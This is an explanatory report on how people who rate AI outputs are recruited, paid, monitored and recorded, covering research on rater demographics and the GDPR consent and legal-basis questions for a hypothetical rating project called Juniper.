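# Consent, privacy and labor protections for people whose judgments train AI

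## Who rates AI outputs and what is recorded about them

Companies that build AI models train them partly on human judgments. Someone picks the better of two chatbot answers, marks a reply as harmful, or rewrites a clumsy paragraph, and the company uses the result to adjust the model. People who do this are called raters, and their judgments are called feedback, which can be a ranking, score, label, correction or written reason. Raters include American lawyers, office workers in Nairobi, and anyone who has pressed the thumbs-up under a chatbot's reply. Many work through a go-between and never learn whose model they are training.

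Collecting feedback on AI outputs usually involves collecting information about the raters, such as a passport scan, bank account details, their native language and the number of seconds they spend on each answer. Privacy law governs these records and labor law governs the work, so both bear on questions such as whether a rater can refuse screen recording and keep the job.

### From one choice to a trained model

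A language model first learns to predict text from a huge body of raw writing. *Humans in the AI loop*, an explainer from the British campaign group Privacy International, describes two later stages that depend on people: supervised learning, in which the model learns from examples that people have labeled, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The simplest RLHF task is a comparison. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet. The model writes two answers, A and B. A rater sees them side by side and clicks B. The software stores the question, both answers, the choice, the time and a code for the rater, such as R-0417. Records that link each judgment to the person who made it are called rater-level data.

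One row on its own is nearly worthless. The lab (the company that trains the model) gathers many thousands and uses them to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a number, r. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the gap between two scores fixes the chance that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

P(rater prefers B to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(A) − r(B)))

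If B scores 2 and A scores 1, the predicted chance that a rater picks B is 73%. If the scores are equal, it is 50%. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. No rater needs to look at the new answers, but the click about the carpet now has a very small effect on how the model answers other people's questions.

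This plain version of the formula has no term for the rater, so a nurse's click and a student's click count the same, and the training would run just as well without the code R-0417. Companies keep the code to pay the rater, to find careless raters and remove their rows, or to study whether groups of people disagree.

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to describe an OpenAI project in which hundreds of contractors rate ChatGPT's replies to real users. The rater picks a task from a dashboard, reads what the user typed, summarizes what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of generated responses. One aim is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. The dashboard leaves out the username, and OpenAI filters the conversations to try to remove personal information, though it acknowledges that the filter misses some. Some tasks also include a summary of the user's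 earlier chats, which can mention where in the world the user may live. A single record can therefore contain information about both the rater and the user.

On other projects, raters write the test itself. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of a feature in The Verge, describes a project at the data company Mercor on which several hundred people wrote sample questions, then ideal answers, then long lists of criteria for what made an answer ideal. Each task took hours. A computer can check whether code runs but not whether advertising copy or a financial analysis is good, so labs pay professionals to write out the criteria. This also changes the privacy problem, because several hours of a lawyer's written reasoning may reveal much more about the lawyer than a choice between A and B does.

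### The people who rate

Crowdworkers take small tasks from an online marketplace such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They work at home, usually for a fixed sum per task, and the platform treats them as independent contractors. Outsourced employees do similar work in an office, with shifts and supervisors. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for the German development agency GIZ, sorts the business into six models but finds that platforms and outsourcing firms dominate in South Asia, Southeast Asia and Africa. Office staff have colleagues to organize with and a little more stability, but they are monitored more closely, and most are on short-term contracts.

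Labs recruit expert contractors for their knowledge of fields such as medicine, tax law and condensed matter physics. Research participants answer questions for studies, often on platforms such as Prolific, which now supplies participants to AI companies as well as universities. The two groups overlap. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, experts make up 30% of Prolific's participants. University studies normally go through ethics review, but commercial jobs on the same platform may not, even if they look identical to participants.

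Ordinary users also rate AI outputs, for example by pressing thumbs-up. They do this without pay, a vendor or a work contract, and probably don't think of it as work. Labor law offers them little protection, but privacy law still applies because the lab may already hold their account information and the whole conversation.

These labels describe jobs better than they describe people. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* interviews a journalist who did crowdwork for the data company Invisible Technologies. She anonymized images, annotated data and checked language in Urdu and English, and her earnings depended on how many tasks she finished. GIZ notes that Uber began a pilot in September 2025 that lets its drivers in 12 Indian cities label data.

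### From lab to vendor to rater

Labs usually buy feedback from a vendor instead of recruiting raters directly. The vendor may be an online platform or an outsourcing firm with offices and employees. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the vendors that supply professionals to companies such as OpenAI and Meta. Vendors are not always independent of the labs. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the vendor Scale AI in June 2025, according to *Data Workers*, from the newsletter AI for Social Impact.

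Raters need to know which companies are responsible for their work before they can object to something, but this can be hard to find out. Katya, the pseudonymous writer in 凤凰网's account, answered a LinkedIn advertisement from Crossing Hurdles, which led her to Mercor, which put her on a project for someone her managers called only "the client". Privacy International cites Kenyan labelers on Remotasks who did not know that Scale AI owned the platform, and who worked on projects with code names such as "Pillbox Bratwurst". At GIZ's consultation on Africa, participants said that layers of subcontracting made it difficult for workers to tell who was responsible for their wages or grievances.

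Figures for the size of the workforce come mostly from vendors and need some care. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), by Mercor's chief executive, announces a $20 billion valuation and puts the company's network at more than five million experts. But earlier in 2026 Mercor said that around 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to an extract from The Verge on the research blog beSpacific. That is 0.6% of five million, so the larger number presumably counts mostly people who have signed up or who work very rarely. Mercor was paying out over $1.5 million a day, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report of November 2025. Spread over 30,000 people, that is about $350 a week each. The figures are from different months, so this is rough, but it looks much more like pay for part-time or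 interrupted work than full-time professional pay. Scale AI's claim to more than 700,000 graduates, also in the beSpacific extract, is probably a sign-up count as well.

Hourly pay varies by a factor of several hundred. GIZ cites rates of $1.50 and $2 among some informally employed workers in lower-income countries, from sources published between 2024 and 2025. It also cites 2023 reports that contractors in the United States earned about $15 an hour working on ChatGPT, while Kenyans doing similar work earned less than $2. PYMNTS reports advertised rates of $170 an hour for condensed matter physicists and up to $400 for civil rights attorneys. Slashdot mentions rates of up to $1,000 an hour from Surge AI for startup chief executives and venture capital partners.

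AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a job board that lists the platforms' own vacancies, had 4,968 open roles on December 5, 2026, with a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates. Its companion page, *The AI Training Rate Card*, shows that the median offer in law, medicine and finance ranged from $12 an hour at Welo Data to $300 at Surge AI, 25 times as much. Among roles open to US residents, the highest median was still 12.5 times the lowest, so hiring in lower-wage countries explains only part of the gap. These are advertised rates, and raters can earn much less per hour they actually spend. The board also probably misses most people on outsourcing firms' payrolls, so $50 should not be read as the typical rater's wage.

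### What a project records

The records fall into four groups. The first is feedback: on Project Lily, the rater's summary, ratings and critique.

The second category is identity and payment details. Vendors have to know whom they are paying, and many want to know more than that. Before her first task, Katya had an on-camera interview with an AI system, signed a contract and agreed to a background check. A file like hers can include a worker's face, voice, résumé, address and bank account.

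The third category is demographics and psychological traits. Projects commonly record age, gender, education and language, and some ask about religion or politics or include a personality test. They often have to record language because it determines which tasks a person can do. Language can also determine pay. Privacy International reports rates of $23 an hour for expert Finnish speakers and $5.64 for expert Bulgarian writers.

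Behavioral traces, the last group, are records of how a rater works, such as timings, keystrokes, mouse movements and screen captures. Raters on Remotasks worked against an on-screen timer, and if it ran out before they finished a task, the task apparently went back to the common pool. Katya had to install monitoring software on her own computer.

Behavioral traces and feedback can overlap. The forty seconds a rater spends on a comparison is a behavioral trace, but a researcher might read it as a measure of how hard the choice was, which makes it close to feedback.

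### Some legal terms

The most useful terms for describing these records come from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The file doesn't have to include the person's name. The row marked R-0417 is personal data when the vendor holds it, because the vendor can look up who R-0417 is.

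The controller is the organization that decides why and how personal data are used, and it is legally responsible for that use. A company that only handles the data on a controller's instructions is a processor. A lab that specifies which judgments and which facts about raters to collect will often be a controller of that data, even if it never meets a rater. The vendor is also a controller, for its own payroll data.

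Special-category data, which include ethnicity, health, beliefs, sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone, get stricter protection. A face template that software computes from a rater's photograph to confirm identity counts as biometric data, though the photograph itself does not.

People in the industry often say "anonymous" when they mean "pseudonymized". Pseudonymized data have codes in place of names, and someone could still link the codes back to people. Data are anonymous only if nobody could reasonably work out who the people are, and the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. Destroying the list linking codes to names may not be enough, because the remaining details can still identify someone, for example if the dataset includes only one 61-year-old Estonian-speaking midwife.

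The remaining distinction, between employees and independent contractors, comes from labor law. An employee typically has a right to a minimum wage, paid leave and social insurance, and some protection against dismissal. An independent contractor is nominally a separate business and gets few of these. Misclassification means treating a worker as a contractor when they are legally an employee. Courts in many countries give more weight to the facts of the work, especially who controls it, than to the wording of the contract. Experts whom GIZ consulted described misclassification as widespread on platforms in South Asia.

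### Content moderators

A content moderator reviews material that users have posted and decides, for instance, whether it stays up, while a rater's judgments are used to train or test a model. The same vendors often sell both services, and people move between the two jobs. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) found that nearly everyone he spoke to in Nairobi had done one of these jobs or knew someone who had. Sama, a large employer there, has worked for both Meta and OpenAI. One of his interviewees, Michael Geoffrey Asia, worked for a data labeling company but handled material one would expect a moderator to see, annotating pornography frame by frame for eight hours a day.

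Studies of working conditions, including GIZ's, often treat moderators and annotators together, and much of the evidence on surveillance and trauma comes from moderators. The moderators and annotators in GIZ's consultations reported having seconds per item and queues of hundreds or thousands of items per shift. Findings about them probably hold for a rater who labels violent text at a similar pace, but they are a poor guide to the working conditions of an attorney who spends three hours grading one legal memo.

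### An invented project: Juniper

A hypothetical lab in California wants its chatbot to give better answers about health, law and everyday problems. It hires one vendor, which supplies 1,500 raters for twelve weeks under the project name Juniper.

| Raters | Country | Arrangement with the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | Kenya | Employees in the vendor's Nairobi office, on three-month contracts |
| 400 | Philippines | Contractors at home, paid per accepted task |
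| 250 | Germany | Contractors at home, paid per accepted task |
| 250 | United States | Expert contractors (150 doctors and nurses, 100 lawyers), paid by the hour |

Each rater compares about 800 pairs of answers and writes a sentence explaining each choice. Three raters judge each pair, which gives 1.2 million judgments on 400,000 pairs. About one pair in twenty deals with suicide, abuse or violence.

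The vendor checks each rater's passport against a selfie, stores bank details, times every task and takes a screenshot every ten minutes. The lab has also asked for a questionnaire to learn whether different groups prefer different answers. The questionnaire covers age, gender, education, first language, ethnicity, religion and political leaning, and ends with a short personality test. The lab receives the judgments, questionnaires and timings under rater codes. The vendor keeps the screenshots and the list linking codes to names.

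The lab wants to reuse the data for later models and publish part of it for outside researchers. In its invitation, the vendor told raters only that they would help improve an AI assistant.

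## Deciding which facts about raters to record

The lab behind Juniper has good reason to suspect that different groups of raters prefer different answers. Such differences do exist, and a lab that only averages ratings will miss them. But that doesn't mean the Juniper lab needs all eight parts of its questionnaire, from age to the personality test. Most such traits poorly predict how any one person will rate, and many raters would rather not reveal them.

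### The case for knowing who rates

Suppose five people rate a joke about deafness and four find it harmless, so a majority vote marks it as harmless. If the fifth rater is the only deaf person in the group, the vote discards the judgment of the one person the joke could hurt. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) makes this argument about hate speech, where members of the targeted group may be a small fraction of the raters.

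Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Whose Ground Truth?* that crowdwork platforms treat workers as interchangeable, so a model learns the values of whoever happened to do the work. They cite evidence that, among people who have experienced online abuse, women are more likely than men to identify it as abuse. They also warn that useful experience doesn't always match demographic categories. In one study they discuss, input from feminist and antiracist activists improved hate speech models, and a question about gender or ethnicity would not have identified those activists.

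### Three datasets built to show disagreement

Most annotation projects collect three to five ratings per item, which is too few to compare groups. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had 123 people in the United States rate the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. The researchers aimed for equal numbers in 12 groups defined by three age bands and four racial or ethnic categories. After dropping 19 raters for poor work, they had 104 ratings per conversation. (A second part of the dataset has 990 conversations and raters in both India and the United States.) Raters consented to the demographic questions, answered them after the rating task, and could choose "Prefer not to answer".

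On one measure, Latine raters agreed with each other significantly more than the other groups did. But without the 13 multiracial raters, the final pool averages fewer than eight people per group across the 12 groups, so one or two unusual people could shift a group's result.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers more people and more topics. The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the replies. Participants described their ethnicity and religion in their own words, and every demographic question had a "Prefer not to say" option. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Random samples of 100 people also gave noisy rankings, so some of this movement may be chance.

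Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting different samples of people choose one model for everybody. In the American data, a sample of 100 white people appeared to choose better than a representative sample of 100 when the results were averaged over the whole population, but its choices left non-white people worse off.

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, looked for reasons behind such differences. They recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, and asked each to rate how offensive 40 social media comments were. At least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments. Participants then answered a 36-item questionnaire on moral values, which scored them from 1 to 5 on each of six dimensions: care, equality, proportionality, authority, loyalty and purity.

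The researchers grouped raters by region and, separately, into six clusters by moral values. For each group they divided agreement among members by agreement with outsiders, so a result above 1 means members agree more with each other than with outsiders. The regions scored between 1.00 and 1.36. The moral clusters ranged from 0.75 to 1.46, so the members of one cluster agreed more with outsiders than with each other. This is useful for Juniper because the vendor already knows which country each rater works in, and region separated people more consistently than the 36 questions did. But agreement was weak in every group. Even the most cohesive cluster reached only 0.18 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

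### From group averages to individuals

The ecological fallacy is inferring an individual's behavior from the average of their group. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether it matters when predicting raters' labels. They added group-specific layers to models that predict each rater's toxicity labels and found no significant improvement.

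A real difference between groups can be useless for predicting individual judgments. Suppose 30% of younger raters and 40% of older raters find a reply harmful, and the pool has equal numbers of each. Without knowing anyone's age, the best guess for every rater is "harmless", which is right 65% of the time. Knowing their ages doesn't improve the guesses, because most raters in both groups find the reply harmless. Age explains only about 1% of the variation in the labels. But with 400 raters in each group, the ten-point gap is about three times its standard error, so an analyst would probably detect it.

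Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, put this into a formula:

judgment = baseline for the text + shift for the rater's demographic profile + personal remainder

Averaging the judgments of n raters divides the variance from their individual differences by n but leaves systematic shifts in place. In DICES, D3CODE and a third dataset, no single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in labels for the same text. Giving untrained models the raters' demographics raised their accuracy at predicting individual judgments from 0.587 to at most 0.589, and slightly lowered the accuracy of trained models. When untrained models predicted the average judgment of the whole pool, demographics reduced their mean squared error from 0.191 to as little as 0.128.

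Even a figure as small as 6.2% can reflect a large difference between groups. If two groups were equal in size and opinion were evenly split overall, it would correspond to a gap of about 25 percentage points. These results support collecting some demographics to compare groups, but give little reason to collect them to predict individuals.

Which traits matter also seems to depend on the task. In *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of human judgments about AI harm, a model with 24 predictors built from raters' traits explained about 7% of the variance in ratings. Experience of online toxicity and frequent social media use were the strongest positive predictors. The researchers' selection method dropped ethnicity, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion, although these may still matter when combined with other traits.

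In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied why rater traits sometimes improve predictions of individuals' labels. They trained a language model on five datasets with a total of 2,614 raters. For raters whose other labels the model had seen in training, adding age, gender, race and education improved the predictions. Adding a code that identified each rater improved them much more, and adding both was no better than the code alone. For new raters, the four traits hardly improved the predictions.

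The gains from traits were largest for raters whose combination of traits nobody else in the test data shared. The model was apparently using the combination as a name tag. This is awkward for anyone who collects traits to predict individuals, because the traits help most when they single somebody out. (The chance that this happens in a real dataset is a subject for the section on re-identification.)

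A rater's past ratings are usually more useful than demographics for predicting new ones. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of describing a rater to a model: examples of past ratings, a short text about the rater's values that another model inferred from those ratings, and demographics. On four large datasets, the past ratings significantly improved predictions, and the inferred text preserved over 70% of the information in them. Demographics generally added little, except in a survey of political opinions, where party affiliation helped a lot.

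A lab may need only a few ratings per person to model individual raters. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes earlier work in which a few labels per person on highly controversial texts were enough to beat a general model by a wide margin. The lab can therefore start with the judgments it already buys. The privacy problem remains, since a text about someone's inferred values can be as revealing as a questionnaire.

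### Questions about habits and opinions

Another option is to ask raters about their experience online instead of their identity. Fleisig and colleagues used a dataset that recorded which kinds of sites raters used, whether they had seen toxic content or been its target, and whether they thought toxic comments were a problem. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, a model given only the text had an average error of 0.88 points when predicting individual ratings. Adding either demographics or the survey answers reduced the error to 0.79, and adding both reduced it to 0.69.

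Three questions did as well as the full set of demographics: the rater's race, the types of social media they used, and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem. The shorter questionnaire was less intrusive but still asked about race. Single questions did badly. Race alone left the error at 0.88, and gender or political leaning alone produced a larger error than using no information about the rater.

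These gains are larger than those in the 2025 experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues. The difference may be partly because the answers in Fleisig and colleagues' data could identify individual raters, since fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of answers belonged to more than one rater. This is less of a concern in the three-question version, where an average of 31 raters shared each combination of answers, although group sizes varied enormously.

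Questions closely related to the task tend to predict ratings best. In *Who and What?* (2026), the only rater characteristics that predicted toxicity ratings in all three splits of the data were whether the rater was fine with seeing the particular post and whether they wanted it removed. These are practically second judgments of the post, and a lab can collect them without asking about the rater's background.

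A more detailed picture of someone's life does not necessarily help either. Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict Reddit users' verdicts on other people's disputes from what the users had revealed about their families, jobs and opinions (*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*). Predictions were 71.4% accurate with five comments on similar topics and 68.8% accurate with 30. About 70% of all verdicts cleared the poster, so guessing "not at fault" every time would have been about as accurate.

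### When raters would rather not answer

Traits are only useful if people report them truthfully. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, asked workers on Mechanical Turk which questions make them abandon a task or answer untruthfully. Of the 148 workers whose responses the researchers kept, 79.6% said they would answer untruthfully if a question felt like a violation of privacy. Questions about age had this effect on 52.0%, gender on 41.5% and education on 32.2%. Some worried that others would hold their education against them. The other questions workers most often mentioned as prompting false answers were about names, phone numbers and zip codes.

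False answers make it harder to compare groups of raters, which is the reason for asking these questions. If one in five people in each of two equal groups ticks the other group's box, a true gap of ten points between the groups will appear as six. Answer options that don't fit have a similar effect, and 38.2% of the workers said that questions about gender often failed to capture their identity.

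The survey covers one platform, where spam is common and workers have good reason to distrust strangers. Juniper, however, has already seen its Nairobi employees' passports, so they can't easily lie about their age, and they may not feel free to leave a question blank. Huang and colleagues suggest that having a good reputation and clearly explaining why a question is asked can partly solve the problem.

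### Personality and moral values

Researchers record raters' psychological traits to explain disagreements that remain after accounting for age or country. The evidence that personality tests help with this is weak. *P1SCO* (2026), which studies how people label social aspects of text, compares raters' labels with their scores on the Big Five, the standard set of personality traits. It reports small correlations, such as one between openness and labeling a text as being about knowledge, and calls the results exploratory.

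Small projects can easily find patterns that aren't there. *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, examined whether annotators made better predictions about people who resembled them. With two annotators, sharing the person's gender seemed to matter a great deal (a correlation of 0.78), but the effect collapsed when a third joined. The project also collected scores on questionnaires that screen for attention deficit disorder and autism, but no similarity in traits predicted accuracy consistently.

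Such scores reveal more about a rater than a preference between two chatbot answers does. A screening score is health information, and answers about purity or authority may hint at religion or politics. A vendor that holds a conscientiousness score could use it to decide whose contract to renew. The five annotators for *MFTCXplain* (2025), a multilingual hate speech dataset, reported their sexual orientation, household income, religion and Dark Triad scores, which measure narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Persian, Italian and English each had one annotator. The stated aim was transparency, but no one can estimate the effect of a trait from five people, and a profile of the only Persian annotator describes one particular person.

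D3CODE had the best justification for asking raters psychological questions, because it studied moral values and thousands of people answered. Neither reason applies to a commercial project that adds a personality test only because the results might be interesting.

### Timings and other behavioral traces

Behavioral traces mostly help catch careless work. In DICES, suspiciously short working times helped Aroyo and colleagues decide which 19 raters to drop. Timings are a less reliable measure of how hard a question was, since a long pause may only mean that the rater was interrupted.

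Traces become less informative once raters know the rule. Workers told Huang and colleagues that when a task has a minimum response time, they often do something else until the time is up, so four minutes of recorded time may include only thirty seconds of reading.

A log that covers several weeks can show when someone sleeps, takes breaks or works a second job. Typing rhythm differs enough between people that some security software uses it to recognize them, and a tremor or a wrist injury could plausibly show up in mouse movements. Screenshots can capture a private message or a bank balance. A project that only needs to spot people clicking at random can use just the total time per batch and a few control questions, like the five obviously inoffensive comments that Davani and colleagues mixed into each set of 40.

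### Choosing the fields for Juniper

The GDPR's data minimization principle requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. The lab therefore has to decide on the purpose before it writes the questionnaire, and it can make the decision in five steps.

1. Write down the analysis, including the groups to compare and the number of people expected in each.
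2. Drop every field that the analysis doesn't use.
3. Make the remaining fields as coarse as the analysis allows.
4. Offer "prefer not to say" on every question, with no effect on pay or future work.
5. Store the traits apart from the judgments, under a different code, and let only the analyst join them.

The first step exposes a flaw in Juniper's design, which has only three people judge each pair of answers. No single pair can therefore show how 250 Germans differ from 600 Kenyans. The lab could instead have all 1,500 raters judge the same 40 pairs, which is 5% of each person's work. It could then compare countries, age bands, women and men, and people who do or don't have English as a first language. In a group of 125 people, the share preferring one answer to a given pair has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. In a group of ten, it is about 16 percentage points, so recording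 categories that small isn't useful.

The table applies the procedure to the eight parts of the questionnaire and two behavioral traces.

| Field | Use in the written analysis | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Compare age bands | Keep as 18–29, 30–49, and 50 or over |
| Gender | Compare women and men, especially on pairs about abuse | Keep, with an optional self-description where that is safe |
| Education | None; the vendor knows which raters are doctors, nurses or lawyers | Drop |
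| First language | Check whether native speakers of English prefer different answers | Reduce to "English: yes or no" |
| Ethnicity | None for judgments; useful for checking who is missing in the US | Ask in the US only, and give the lab only totals |
| Religion | None | Drop |
| Political leaning | None | Drop |
| Personality test | None | Drop |
| Time per task | Find careless raters | Vendor keeps the times; lab gets a pass or fail |
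| Screenshots | None | Keep out of the dataset |

Some of these decisions are debatable. In Kenya, a person's first language often reveals their ethnic group, so the table reduces it to yes or no. Raters' political leaning might affect their answers about abortion law or gun ownership. If the lab wants to study that, it should add the comparison to its written analysis and ask only the American raters. Ethnicity and political opinions are special-category data under the GDPR, so asking the German raters about them would bring further conditions, which the next section covers.

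The usual reward model doesn't use information about the rater, so the training copy of the data can leave out both the traits and the rater codes. The analyst should treat "prefer not to say" as a separate answer and report how often raters in each country chose it. People who decline probably differ from people who answer, so a high rate in one country would make comparisons with that country less reliable.

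Storing facts about raters separately from their judgments only partly protects their privacy in this project, because raters also explain every choice in a sentence. A rater who writes "as a Catholic nurse, I would never say this to a patient" has put their religion and occupation into the judgment file. The instructions should ask raters to leave such details out, and someone should check the sentences before the lab shares them.

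### What goes missing when nobody asks

A lab could also follow this procedure too strictly and record too little. If it records nothing about its raters, neither it nor anyone outside can discover that almost none of them are over 50. Fleisig and colleagues cite research in which combined labels matched the views of white annotators better than those of Black annotators, who were underrepresented in the pool. The GDPR's rule requires data to be "adequate", so data too limited for their purpose don't meet it.

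D3CODE shows that leaving out a field can limit a dataset even when the reason is good. Davani and colleagues did not collect raters' sexual orientation because it was highly sensitive, and they set no recruitment quota for non-binary people because giving that answer is unsafe in many countries. Yet 40% of the comments mentioned groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion, and these comments caused the most disagreement between regions. The dataset can't show whether gay raters judged the comments about gay people differently from other raters. Not asking was probably still right in countries where an honest answer could put someone in danger.

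A lab might try to fill such gaps by telling a language model to answer as a member of the missing group. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* with 23 models on ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. Without a demographic profile, the models' predictions were closest to the ratings of white, college-educated raters. Adding a profile moved the predictions toward the real ratings of majority groups and away from those of minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness. In one example, four women rated a profane comment about laws on women's bodies. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. A Llama model told to answer as a woman assigned 84% probability to "not offensive at all".

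The lab therefore has to recruit the people whose views are missing and check that it has done so. It rarely needs to link traits to individual judgments to check this. Denton and colleagues suggest publishing aggregate figures on the pool's make-up. Juniper's vendor could run a short, optional survey without rater codes, report totals for each country, and merge any category with only a few people. If the totals showed that only 12 of the 250 German raters were over 50, the lab could recruit more before collecting the remaining judgments.

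## Choosing a legal basis and asking for consent to future uses

Juniper's vendor told raters only that they would help improve an AI assistant. Someone who accepts a job on those terms agrees to do the work, but does not clearly agree to let the lab publish it or reuse it for models nobody has designed yet. The lab wants to do both, so it has to decide which uses need permission and how to ask people who depend on the project for income.

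### Three agreements that people call consent

Ethical consent is a person's agreement to take part after learning what the work involves and what could go wrong. GDPR consent is permission to use personal data for a stated purpose. A rater may also sign a contract assigning copyright and other rights in their work to the vendor, which passes them to the lab.

A project can have any of these without the others. A university can have participants sign an ethics form but rely on its public task, not their consent, as its legal basis for using the data. A contractor can sign away all rights in 800 written explanations without knowing that some will be about suicide. The lab may own the copyright in the Catholic nurse's explanation, but she keeps her data protection rights over what it reveals about her.

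*A View From Somewhere* (Andrews, Joniak and Xiang, 2023) presents a dataset on how people perceive faces, with 638,180 judgments from 1,645 Mechanical Turk workers who consented to the use of their study data. Other researchers can download the dataset, which lists the rater's code, age, nationality, ancestry and gender identity with each judgment. A rater might be willing to let the researchers analyze their judgments but not want their ancestry attached to every one of them in a public file. If a consent form refers only to "study data", which covers both uses, the rater can't agree to one and refuse the other.

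### What makes consent valid

The EU's national privacy regulators agree on common guidance through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) set out the conditions for consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous.

"Unambiguous" means the person does something clear, such as ticking an empty box. "Informed" means they know at least who the controller is, what data it wants and why, and that they can withdraw consent. The consent request must name every controller that relies on the consent, so a lab that appears only as "the client" can't rely on it.

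Consent is "specific" when people can choose separately for each purpose. The EDPB quotes earlier guidance that purposes such as "future research" or "improving users' experience" are usually too vague. "Help improve an AI assistant" is probably too vague as well.

"Freely given" is the hardest condition to meet with raters, because people must be able to refuse without suffering for it. The EDPB says employees can give free consent only in exceptional circumstances, when refusing has no adverse consequences at all. In its example, a film crew wants to shoot in an office, and anyone who doesn't want to be filmed gets an equivalent desk elsewhere. Juniper's Nairobi employees are on three-month contracts and may tick "yes" to everything in the hope that their contracts will be renewed. Contractors can be just as dependent. The EDPB says imbalances of power also occur outside employment, and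 a German contractor who earns most of their income from this vendor's tasks can lose that work without a formal dismissal.

Consent can be valid when raters are paid, but it becomes a problem if they lose work for refusing something the work doesn't require. The GDPR allows some incentives, but the controller must prove that consent was still freely given. For example, Juniper could pay raters €3 for a five-minute questionnaire, including those who answer "prefer not to say" to every question, but it could not send fewer tasks to those who skip it.

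### Contract and legitimate interests

The GDPR allows organizations to use personal data on six legal bases, one of which is consent. Another, contract, covers data that are strictly necessary to carry out an agreement with that person, such as bank details for paying wages. It doesn't cover reusing a rater's judgments three years later, since the vendor can pay the rater without reusing them.

Legitimate interests is a broader basis. The controller identifies a lawful interest, checks that it needs the data to pursue it, and weighs the interest against the effect on the person. People can object, and the controller must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

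Training Juniper's chatbot on raters' choices would probably pass, because raters know that a model will learn from their work and the lab can remove their codes first. Storing the coded records indefinitely because they might be useful would probably fail the necessity test. Some vendors apply this basis more broadly, and Scale AI relies on it even for screen capture.

However, a controller can rely on legitimate interests only if it has properly informed people of those interests. The German Federal Administrative Court has confirmed this, according to Baker McKenzie's *HR Privacy and Workplace AI Newsletter*. Juniper's invitation is therefore too vague for this basis as well.

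The lab must also choose before it collects anything. The EDPB says a controller can't ask for consent and then switch to legitimate interests when the consent turns out to be invalid. Asking permission for something the lab will do anyway is misleading. For the German raters, a sensible division would be:

| Use of the data | Legal basis | What the rater can do |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the rater | Contract | Nothing, if they want to be paid |
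| Keep tax records | Legal obligation | Correct mistakes |
| Train and test this chatbot and later versions | Legitimate interests | Object |
| Compare age bands, or women and men | Consent | Refuse or withdraw |
| Publish individual judgments | Consent | Refuse or withdraw |

The GDPR probably covers these 250 people even if neither company has an office in Europe, because the vendor monitors their behavior there. Kenya's 2019 data protection law and the Philippines' 2012 law list similar legal bases. The United States has no general federal equivalent, though California's privacy law has covered data about employees and contractors since 2023. Giving everyone the German terms would be simpler and fairer than writing four sets.

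### The extra condition for sensitive data

Processing special-category data requires both one of the six legal bases and a condition from Article 9 of the GDPR, as ISW Legal's *Processing of special categories of personal data* explains. The best-known Article 9 condition is explicit consent, which a rater might give by signing a sentence such as "I agree that the lab may record my religion to compare the answers that religious groups prefer."

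Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9* lists the other conditions, which include duties under employment law, legal claims and research with safeguards. Improving a company's chatbot is not one of them. The research condition also has to rest on EU or national law, and a lab tuning a commercial product would have trouble meeting it. To ask the German raters about religion or politics, Juniper would need their explicit consent, and they would have to be able to refuse without negative consequences.

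### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Digital Omnibus is a package of amendments to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The part that delays deadlines in the AI Act has been in force since July 2026, but the part that amends the GDPR is not yet law. EU member states, meeting as the Council, agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026. According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, the European Parliament should settle its position in February 2027, and then the two will negotiate with the Commission. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) counts more than 1,000 amendments on privacy tabled by members of Parliament, so the text could change a good deal.

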